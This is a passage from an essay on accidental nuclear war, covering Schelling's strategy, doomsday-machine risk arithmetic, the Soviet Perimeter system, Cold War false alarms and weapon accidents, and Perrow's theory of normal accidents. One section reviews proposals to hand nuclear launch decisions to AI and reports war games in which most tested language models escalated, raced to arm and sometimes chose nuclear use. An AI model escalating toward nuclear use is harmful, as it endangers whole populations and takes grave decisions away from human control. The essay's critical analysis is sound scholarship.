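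The technical rebuttal has less force against accidental war in general. Requiring bombers to receive a positive order before they attack guards against a lost message, but not against a false message that looks genuine or a real order from someone who should not have given it, as in *Red Alert*. *Time* assured its readers that only the president could order an attack, but declassified documents later showed that President Eisenhower had given some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

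A better black box also cannot correct a president who mistakenly thinks that enemy missiles are on their way. In *Accidental War*, an early 1960s essay in *New Left Review*, Goldstein and Miller put more weight on fallible judgement than on faulty weapons. Hook's claim that the novel distracted readers from a greater danger is harder to settle, because it compares two risks that neither side had measured.

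### Schelling's answer: accidents and decisions

Schelling had already complained that writers could easily imagine accidents but found it much harder to trace how one would lead to war. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, for example, an Albanian bomb on Naples sets off a string of confusions that ends humanity. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, a stray rocket hits the Syrian port of Latakia. Both novels are mostly about the aftermath.

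His own answer was that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident can trigger the decision, so the remedy is both to prevent accidents and to arrange forces so that a frightened government has no good reason to attack.

A frightened government attacks because it believes that if war is coming anyway, it will be better off striking first. Suppose a country would lose 100 million people if its enemy struck first, and 60 million if it struck first itself. After a warning, its leaders estimate the probability q that the enemy is attacking. If they wait, they expect to lose q × 100 million people. If they strike, they lose 60 million for certain, so striking looks better once q passes 60 percent. If well-protected missiles reduced the advantage of striking first, so that the country would lose 95 million people by doing so, its leaders would need to be more than 95 percent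 sure that the enemy was attacking.

The enemy is making the same calculation. Each side knows that the other might attack out of fear, which makes both more afraid, so the estimate of q can rise even though neither wants a war. Schelling concluded that although making an enemy afraid of retaliation deters him, making him afraid of a surprise attack can push him to attack.

Schelling therefore distinguished a force prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air may lead to more crashes than keeping them on the ground. But aircraft already in flight survive an attack on their bases, so leaders can take longer to assess an ambiguous warning. The enemy knows this and can be calmer too. For the same reason, he thought disarmament might conflict with safety. Fewer weapons may mean fewer accidents, but a country whose remaining weapons are easy to destroy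 has to react quickly.

Radar and satellites protect a land-based force only if its owner launches on warning, and the warning could be a false alarm. Schelling preferred to spend the money on submarines and mobile missiles, which don't need warning to survive an attack.

He also asked what happens after an incident that stops short of war. If both sides have gone on high alert, each may be afraid to stand down first, and further accidents become more likely while they wait. He proposed that the two sides agree on how to stand down together, with observers who could go where a government invited them and report that it was not preparing an attack. A government could also prevent much guessing by promptly telling the enemy that it knew an explosion was an accident.

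Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, similarly focus on how current AI systems could affect decisions. They worry that these systems could reinforce leaders' cognitive blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, so that a person might still give the order but decide badly.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

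But Schelling did not want to remove all risk of accidental war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described a "threat that leaves something to chance". Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, explains that the idea grew out of the problem of defending West Berlin. NATO could not hold the city against a Soviet assault, and an American promise to start a nuclear war over it was hard to believe if the war would also destroy the United States.

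A government can more credibly threaten to take a step that might lead to nuclear war than to start one deliberately. For instance, it could send troops into a disputed area, knowing that a clash might spread beyond anyone's control. It only has to be willing to accept some chance of nuclear war. The threat is believable because the outcome is partly outside the government's control.

Kahn's machine is meant to make retaliation certain, while Schelling's threat relies on uncertainty and can be much smaller. Backing down also remains possible until events get out of control. But the method requires a real possibility of accident, because a threat that could never go wrong would not frighten anyone. This is hard to reconcile with Schelling's advice on preventing accidental war. A government that followed both would try to keep the risk low in ordinary times and raise it deliberately in a crisis,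 without a reliable way to measure how high it had become. An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, argues that disinformation, vulnerable networks and faster decisions now increase the role of chance in crises, including in ways no government has chosen.

### How rare would false triggers have to be?

Kahn's demand that people consider the consequences of failure can be turned into a calculation. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates of real risk.

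Suppose that without a doomsday machine, a country faces a 1 percent chance of nuclear attack each year, and that the resulting war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100 million, or 1 million deaths a year. The country then builds a machine that cuts the annual chance of attack to 0.01 percent. If anything sets the machine off, it kills 3 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960.

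Let f be the yearly chance of a false trigger. Ignoring the tiny chance of both events in one year, the expected loss with the machine is:

(0.0001 + f) × 3 billion

Attacks alone account for 300,000 expected deaths a year. The machine is better than no machine only if false triggers add fewer than 700,000, so f must be below 700,000 ÷ 3 billion, or about 0.023 percent a year. That is one false trigger in about 4,300 years.

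Stronger deterrence barely helps, because even if the machine prevented every attack, false triggers would have to be rarer than one every 3,000 years. If the Soviets built an equally reliable machine and the chance of attack stayed the same, each machine would have to go about 8,600 years between false triggers. With 8 billion people at risk instead of 3 billion, a single machine would have to go 40,000 years between them.

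In this calculation, a secret machine is worse than no machine. It cannot deter an attack, so the chance of one stays at 1 percent, and the expected loss is 30 million deaths a year even if the machine never misfires.

Engineers would struggle to demonstrate the required reliability. To be 95 percent confident that false triggers are rarer than one every 4,300 years, they would need nearly 13,000 years of operation without one. They could run many copies at once with the explosives disconnected, but the copies might share a coding error that appears only under conditions nobody has tested.

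The calculation also treats 3 billion deaths as thirty times as bad as 100 million. Anyone who thinks human extinction is bad beyond the deaths it involves should demand a lower rate of false triggers. Someone who thinks the annual chance of war without the machine is much higher than 1 percent could accept a higher rate. The case for such a machine therefore depends on its builders knowing two small probabilities quite accurately.

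### Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand"

The Soviet Union did build a partly automated system for retaliation, though not a device for killing everyone. Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, entered service in the 1980s. It was meant to ensure that surviving Soviet missiles could still be launched if an American strike killed the leadership or cut its communications.

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write that Soviet leaders would activate Perimeter only if they feared losing command of their forces. Citing David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, they describe the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order. They also report that Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said the system still works and has been improved.

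According to the usual account, which Hoffman's book helped publicize, people remained involved after the system was activated. A small group of duty officers waited in a protected bunker. They could launch command rockets if the leadership had switched the system on, contact with the high command had been lost, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The rockets would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without the officers.

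This account comes largely from former Soviet insiders. Moscow has not published the system's procedures, so outsiders cannot establish how much freedom the officers had to refuse, or whether they have the same role today. A person in the bunker is a safeguard only if he can tell a real attack from a false one. An officer who cannot reach his superiors and sees signals indicating that war has begun might have little reason to hesitate.

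Even so, Perimeter, unlike Kubrick's machine, stays inactive in normal times, which reduces the risk of an accident. In the illustrative calculation, a system that is on for one week in ten years has about one five-hundredth of the exposure to false triggers as one that is always on. The reduction in danger would be smaller in practice, since leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when alarms and misunderstandings are more likely.

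Schelling's reasoning also suggests a possible advantage of Perimeter. Leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less need to launch on an uncertain warning. This is true even if the enemy has never heard of the system, because the benefit depends on its owners' trust in it. Unlike the film's machine, Perimeter could therefore be useful while secret, although secrecy meant it could not influence American decisions.

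### Proposals to give the job to AI

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to consider going further because they are concerned about what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Cruise missiles that are hard to see on radar could leave even less warning.

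Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to different kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. They acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, since the system would act on its own assessment of the threat. They also concede that AI's "failures are numerous" and that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repetition, as it can the board game Go. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that the United States should continue to reject the idea of its own Dead Hand.

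Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives. The United States could attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to strike. It could put missiles close to its rivals, leaving them as little time to react as Americans had, which might persuade them to negotiate. Or it could build forces that would survive a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles on roads and railways. They objected that the last option would mean accepting many American deaths, damage to the arsenal and possibly the loss of the country's leaders before the United States responded.

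The objection about deaths does not favour automation, because launching American missiles within six minutes would not stop the ones already in flight. A faster response protects the ability to retaliate, but submarines at sea already provide much of that, and faster enemy missiles do not make the submarines easier to find. An attack could still kill the president or cut the links to the submarines. Lowther and McGiffin are right to worry about this, but more durable communications and clear arrangements for who takes command would address it without having a machine judge whether an attack is real.

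The political scientist Horowitz (2026) reaches a related conclusion in the *Texas National Security Review*. Nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident that they can strike back after an attack. The former American officials interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* likewise see no need for an automated American chain of command. A state with a smaller or more vulnerable arsenal might see a need for one, and false triggers in its system would endanger everyone else too.

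Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human control on other grounds in "Salvific User Error", published in the April–May 2026 issue of the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he argues that deterrence needs time, communication and the ability to reconsider, all of which depend on people. The title's "user error" is the kind made by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who ignored procedure and dismissed a false warning in 1983. Orlando sees doubt and fear as part of what has kept deterrence from failing, even though they look like defects in a system designed for speed.

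Orlando supports this with war games in which most of the language models tested, the kind of AI behind chatbots, escalated even from neutral starting points. They also built up arms against one another and, in rare cases, chose to use nuclear weapons. These results are a warning against letting such models make launch decisions, but a model playing a fictional government differs from a system that can only detect missiles and choose from an approved list. He also claims that AI cannot handle new situations, based partly on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, and on an older version of ChatGPT. Newer models may do better on both without being more trustworthy in a nuclear crisis.

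History gives stronger support to his argument that people sometimes stop mistakes, though people also make them. In *Red Alert*, a person causes the failure. Human control is useful when someone can question a warning and has time to do so, and forces that do not have to react at once allow that time.

Orlando accepts that automation might deter. An adversary who suspects that retaliation is automatic, with no human to hesitate, may be less willing to risk an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, also argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, which is one reason a government might want it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in nuclear launches (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*), but Orlando doubts that anyone could guarantee compliance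 with a ban.

Yet the deterrence Orlando describes comes from suspicion, so in principle a country could have some of it without building the system or risking a false trigger. But as Kahn saw with the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, a rival that believes the bluff has a reason to build its own machine, and might build a real one.

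## Nuclear false alarms and weapon accidents

A government that rejects a doomsday machine still has to manage ordinary nuclear weapons, which pose a smaller version of the same problem. A weapon must always explode when the president orders it, because an unreliable deterrent is less effective, and it must never explode otherwise. These requirements conflict because most safeguards against setting off a weapon by mistake also make it slightly harder to set off on purpose.

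One of the first systematic studies of these dangers was RAND's *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958). It proposed fitting weapons with locks and more environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing until they detect conditions that go with authorized use, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. Fred Iklé, a sociologist, worked with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky, and they studied the dangers posed by disturbed people as well as faulty parts. In a recollection reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, a writer who appears to be Iklé says that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that an airman with access to a weapon could have set it off alone.

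A change in bomb design had made the question urgent. Crews used to keep a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule until they needed it, so a crash could at worst set off the ordinary explosives. The "sealed-pit" weapons of the late 1950s held the nuclear material from the start. They were ready for immediate use, which suited Strategic Air Command's plan to keep some of its bombers on constant alert.

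According to declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor", and a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, was more cautious. In 1959 he estimated the risk of a spontaneous detonation at one in a hundred million, excluding human error. He thought that keeping weapons ready for use made safety a matter of "playing percentages", and he feared that someone might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war.

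A simple model shows the trade-off between preventing accidental explosions and avoiding duds. Suppose current can reach a bomb's detonators only through a chain of switches. Each switch has a 1 percent chance of closing by itself in an accident and a 1 percent chance of sticking open when the crew wants it to close. A bomb with one switch then has a 1 percent chance of exploding in an accident and a 1 percent chance of being a dud. With four switches, the chance of an accidental explosion falls to 0.01 to the fourth power, or one in a hundred million, while the chance of a dud rises to about 4 percent. A general may dislike the extra duds, but an engineer should worry more about the assumption that the switches fail independently.

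### How a warning reaches the president

Warning systems face a similar conflict, because they must catch every real launch without raising too many false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) described how the United States handled this conflict. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote it after investigating two false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee.

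Early-warning satellites and radars rely on different physical effects, so one can check the other. If the data are ambiguous, duty officers at four command posts hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. If its commander sees a possible threat, more senior officers join a "threat assessment conference". The last step is a "missile attack conference", which includes the president.

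Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 conferences about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period reached a threat assessment conference, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. So people far below the president, who dealt with odd signals every day, did most of the filtering.

Satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' notice of missiles from Soviet silos. A 1975 RAND report in a National Security Archive collection (2019) estimated that American Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. Under launch on warning, that left only roughly 18 to 23 minutes to check the data, hold the conferences, find the president and decide.

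### Sensor errors: the moon, the sun and a research rocket

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland sent NORAD signals of a massive Soviet missile attack. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 percent. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, radars of this type would give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact.

The radar had detected the moon. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it will place the moon only thousands of miles away instead of about 240,000. Nothing had broken, but the designers had not prepared the system for an echo from so far away.

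In a widely repeated account, a senior NORAD officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting. This made a Soviet attack on the United States seem unlikely.

Accounts differ on how serious the alarm became. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports dozens of missiles and NORAD at its highest alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says that people quickly understood the warning to be false. It publishes extracts from *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a formerly top-secret Institute for Defense Analyses history that also includes the episode. Both accounts may be right if the alarm was severe but short.

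Sunlight caused the best-known Soviet false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new warning satellites. A siren sounded, and his screen showed one missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rocket's flame would stand out against dark space. That night, sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently looked like flames.

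Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors what the signals meant, and he reported a false alarm. He later admitted that he had not been certain, but said that he distrusted the new system and doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles. Ground radars, which would have detected real missiles minutes later, showed nothing.

Petrov clearly stopped a false report from going further, but nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if he had passed it on as real. He did not control any missiles, so his decision mattered only through its effect on others. In some retellings, the Soviet leadership would have fired. US-Soviet relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. However, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither country could have decided to use nuclear weapons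 on data from a single system. The Russian government had an interest in saying this, although a sensible warning system would also work this way. The story rests largely on the memories of Petrov and a few other officers, with no published inquiry like those into the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

Other alarms began with a real object that operators misread. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and reported it as a missile from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he describes wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

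The following March, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from a submarine in the Pacific as part of troop training. NORAD's early estimate of where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The missiles were real and the radar was working, but a missile's target is uncertain while it is still climbing.

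The same uncertainty led to the alarm of 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. To Russian radar operators, its speed and early path resembled those of a missile from an American submarine. One such missile could not destroy Russia's arsenal, but a nuclear explosion high above the country might blind its radars before a larger attack. The warning went up the chain of command, and President Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that Russian leaders use to authorize a nuclear launch.

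Yeltsin and his commanders had perhaps ten minutes at most. Continued radar tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Norway had told Russia about the experiment weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that he came close to ordering a launch and suspect he dramatized the event for political effect. But the failure to pass on a routine notice did bring a scientific experiment to the attention of a president who had the authority to start a nuclear war.

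### An exercise mistaken for an attack: November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD put its interceptors on alert and launched ten fighters. The president's flying command post took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the secretary of defense.

According to the declassified record, technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow moved into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. The press had reported instead that someone had loaded the wrong training tape.

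Programmers had designed the attack shown on the screens to be convincing, but the command posts could reject it because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles. NORAD officers later told Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start, but the aircraft still took off.

The most alarming account comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA. At three in the morning, the military aide William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched at the United States. Brzezinski knew that President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he decided to wait for confirmation before calling him. Odom called again to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he assumed that everyone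 would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Odom told him that the other warning systems showed no launches.

Gates heard this story from Brzezinski and dated it to November 1979. The date may be wrong, because the hour and the figure of 2,200 would also fit the alarm of June 1980, which began at 2:26 a.m. and filled displays with the digit 2. The story's exact times and numbers are therefore weaker evidence than the computer records.

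The cause was fairly easy to remove. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests, but the Pentagon had refused for lack of funds. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, NORAD later got a separate test site at a cost of $16 million. Tests there could not put false missiles on the live screens.

The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Officials in Washington argued for almost three weeks about their answer, then told Moscow that the complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Moscow had reason to worry. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare, and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

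### A faulty chip: June 1980

In March 1980, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June that year, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more.

Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller nevertheless sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because arriving missiles would destroy any bombers still on the ground. The display cleared, and the crews shut down their engines. The display then showed missiles launched from Soviet silos, and later the Pentagon's screens showed missiles launched from submarines.

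Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. The reported missiles did not appear in the sequence a real attack would produce. Different command posts were also receiving different numbers, although they should all have had the same data.

The fault was in equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check the lines. These messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When a 46-cent integrated circuit failed, it replaced some zeros with 2s at random, so that "000" could become "002" or "200".

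The format of NORAD's test messages mattered more than the broken chip. If NORAD had tested the lines with a plain status message, the same chip might have produced nonsense instead of a false attack warning. NORAD also had no display showing what it was sending, so its officers could see no missiles on their screens while other command posts saw them on theirs.

NORAD tried to recreate the error, and on 6 June it succeeded, unintentionally causing another false alarm. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, reports that some bomber crews started their engines. It also states that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, but GAO's later list of such conferences includes 6 June. In July, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail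 again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Engineers then changed the test messages, added checks on outgoing data and gave NORAD a display of what it sent. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with direct sensor data before alerting the crews. Brown still warned Carter that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert, and he relied on "human safeguards" to contain it.

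Hart and Goldwater agreed that people had done their job, and they rejected the idea that the country had been close to starting a nuclear war. Their evidence supports much of this, since several independent checks contradicted the false data at once. But the alarm came when no one expected an attack, and a flying command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

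The senators also worried about the "air of confusion" at the command posts after officers had decided that the data were false. If a real attack came just after stray data, officers might still be looking for a fault. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and respond in turn. An American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were equally good. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that blaming a 46-cent chip drew attention away from deeper faults in the organizations and systems around it.

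### Weapons that fell from the sky

People can judge whether a warning is a false alarm, but a weapon accident may give them no such chance to use their judgment. Around midnight on 23–24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber on airborne alert broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, after developing a fuel leak. Three of its eight crew died, and two hydrogen bombs fell. Both bombs were set to "safe", and nobody could intervene once they had fallen.

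Sandia's investigators found that as the aircraft broke apart, it pulled on the first bomb's lanyards, cords that drew out safety pins as part of the arming process. The pins came out of a generator that powered the bomb, much as they would have if the crew had released it over a target. The bomb began its arming sequence, came down by parachute and landed nearly intact. A switch still in the safe position prevented a nuclear explosion.

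The second bomb fell without a working parachute, and its timer never started the high-voltage battery the bomb needed to explode. The impact turned the indicator on its arming switch to "armed" but damaged the electrical contacts inside.

General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had complained about the lanyards in 1959 because he wanted an arrangement that worked better in operation. He had written of the need for "a point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. In this case the change he wanted was also safer, and a programme to remove the lanyards was already under way when the bomber crashed.

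Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969 and concluded that one "low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe (Connecticut Public, 2013). He found that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* adds that he considered this type of bomb too unsafe for airborne alert. The government had long suggested that the safety devices left little or no danger.

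The switch supports both sides. It worked as designed, so the bomb had not begun to explode. But the same type of switch had failed in other incidents, and the crash had turned the one on the second bomb. The documents are also easy to misread. The National Security Archive first named the second bomb as the closer call, then corrected itself two days later after hearing from Eric Schlosser, who had written a history of nuclear weapon accidents.

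No one can now calculate the chance that the last switch would have failed, but the accident shows that treating the four switches as independent understates the risk. If each switch had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, three of the four would fail in only about four accidents in a million. At Goldsboro the failures were connected, because the forces of the aircraft's break-up pulled out the pins and set the later steps in motion.

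Armed bombers continued to fly for another seven years. In January 1966 one collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain, and conventional explosives in some of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In January 1968 another crashed near Thule, where its four bombs broke up on the sea ice. The second bomber was there partly to watch the Thule radar. Strategic Air Command kept a bomber over the radar at all times so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. A nuclear explosion in such a crash might have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, leaving headquarters with the same evidence it would expect from a Soviet attack. The Pentagon ended airborne alert after the Thule crash.

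The accidents led to stricter safety standards, though sources describe them differently. The Archive gives a limit of one in a million per year on the chance of an accidental detonation in an arsenal of at least ten thousand weapons. Jason Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* applies the one-in-a-million limit to each accident, so the total risk grows with the number of accidents. Weaver also notes that no accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonation has occurred.

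That record is reassuring, but officials have sometimes relied on it too heavily. When Sandia reviewed the arsenal in the mid-1970s, its experts could not show how unsafe a weapon might be in certain kinds of accident. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, since there had been no accidental nuclear explosion so far. Sandia's experts found this disturbing and identified four weapon types that needed urgent attention. A later history, which the National Security Archive also obtained, includes a weapons laboratory's warning that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known".

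Handling errors continued after the Cold War. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana because crews thought the missiles carried no warheads. A lock would have made these weapons harder to use, but it would not have helped anyone notice that they were missing.

### Which failures the remedies address

Four measures from this period became the standard answers to accidental nuclear war. They leave different gaps.

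| Failure | Locks on weapons | Two-person rule | Hotline | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | No help | Little help | Leaders can ask what is happening | Notice of some launches and unexplained detections |
| Faulty component in a warning system | No help | Little help | Leaders can explain an alert | Notice if the false detection seems dangerous |
| Exercise mistaken for an attack | No help | Little help | Leaders can explain an alert | Notice if the false detection seems dangerous |
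| Weapon in a crash | Limited help | No help | The owner can explain an explosion | The owner must report a dangerous accident |
| Unauthorized use | Main protection | Main protection | Leaders can disown the act | The owner must report it |

A permissive action link is an electronic or mechanical lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. In July 1961, Marvin Stern, a research official at the Pentagon, saw accidental detonation as a "finite probability" and proposed interlocks, according to a document summary reposted on OpEdNews. An electronic version was still years from development. The *Document Library* of The President and the Bomb lists a June 1962 presidential memorandum on permissive links for NATO's weapons. The concern was partly about allies, since some American bombs sat on allied aircraft with little more than an American guard to control them.

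*Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, an encyclopedia article, states that most American nuclear weapons received such locks in 1962. That date is too early for much of the arsenal. The first programme covered weapons in Europe, and commanders elsewhere resisted anything that might prevent a launch when communications failed. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command effectively disabled the locks on its Minuteman missiles for years by setting the code to eight zeros, so that nobody would lack the code. The Air Force has denied this.

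Permissive action links mainly stop people who lack the code, so protection against a crash needs other devices. Later American weapons use a "strong link", which keeps electricity from the detonators unless it receives a specific signal, and a "weak link", a part that fails early in a fire and leaves the weapon unable to explode. The pair eases the conflict between ensuring that a weapon always works when ordered and ensuring that it never explodes otherwise, because the weak link disables the weapon only in conditions it should not meet in normal use. Designers also adopted explosives much less likely to go off in a crash.

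Under the two-person rule, which American forces adopted in the late 1950s, nobody may handle or fire a nuclear weapon alone. The rule works well against one disturbed or malicious officer and against some simple mistakes, because a partner can notice them. It protects much less against a false warning. If a faulty chip led the president to order a launch, two officers who received the properly coded order would both carry it out.

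The hotline was meant for leaders who had already received alarming news. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take many hours to arrive. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct link. It began as a teleprinter line, rather than the red telephone of popular image, because written messages reduce the danger of a hasty remark or a poor translation. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite connections.

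On the same day, 30 September 1971, they signed a separate agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use. If an unexplained incident might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, they would notify each other at once, and the weapon's owner would try to make it harmless or destroy it. They would also report unidentified objects on their warning systems, or interference with those systems, if these seemed to create a risk of war. Each would announce planned missile launches that went beyond its territory toward the other. A protocol signed in 1976, and apparently secret until 2013, updated the arrangements for urgent messages about nuclear incidents.

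These agreements adopted much of what Schelling had recommended, but the information has to reach the right people. Norway gave notice of its rocket launch in 1995 even though the 1971 agreement did not bind it, but Russia failed to tell its own radar crews.

The recipient also has to be able to believe a message within minutes. A government planning a surprise attack would have reason to send the same reassurance as one that had made an honest mistake. The hotline is therefore most useful when leaders can check what they hear and their forces can survive long enough for them to wait.

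## Why complex systems fail when nobody intends harm

Locks, second officers and hotlines make an already complicated system more complicated. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such additions cannot make every system safe, because parts can fail together in ways that no designer foresaw. He called the result a "normal accident" because a system's complexity and tight coupling make it inevitable in the long run, even if it is rare. According to *Book Review*, an Ohio University course summary of the book, Perrow compared such accidents to death, which is normal although each person dies only once.

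### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes the sequence. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. The generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so emergency pumps started up to help remove it. But maintenance workers had left those pumps' valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the lamps that would have shown this.

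Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. According to *Book Review*, all this took thirteen seconds.

Cooling water then escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument measured the water level over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators watched the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and saw that its water level was high. They had learned never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. Someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what was wrong. Otherwise, the whole core might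 have melted.

There were four failures: the pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading lamp. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that three of them had happened before and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Very little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

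### Complexity and coupling

Perrow explained such accidents by two properties of a system. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that separate failures can affect one another in ways that operators cannot predict or immediately understand. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex in this sense, while an assembly line is not, because a breakdown in the middle will not unexpectedly disturb a machine near the end. The second is tight coupling, meaning that one step follows another so fast or rigidly that operators have no time to intervene.

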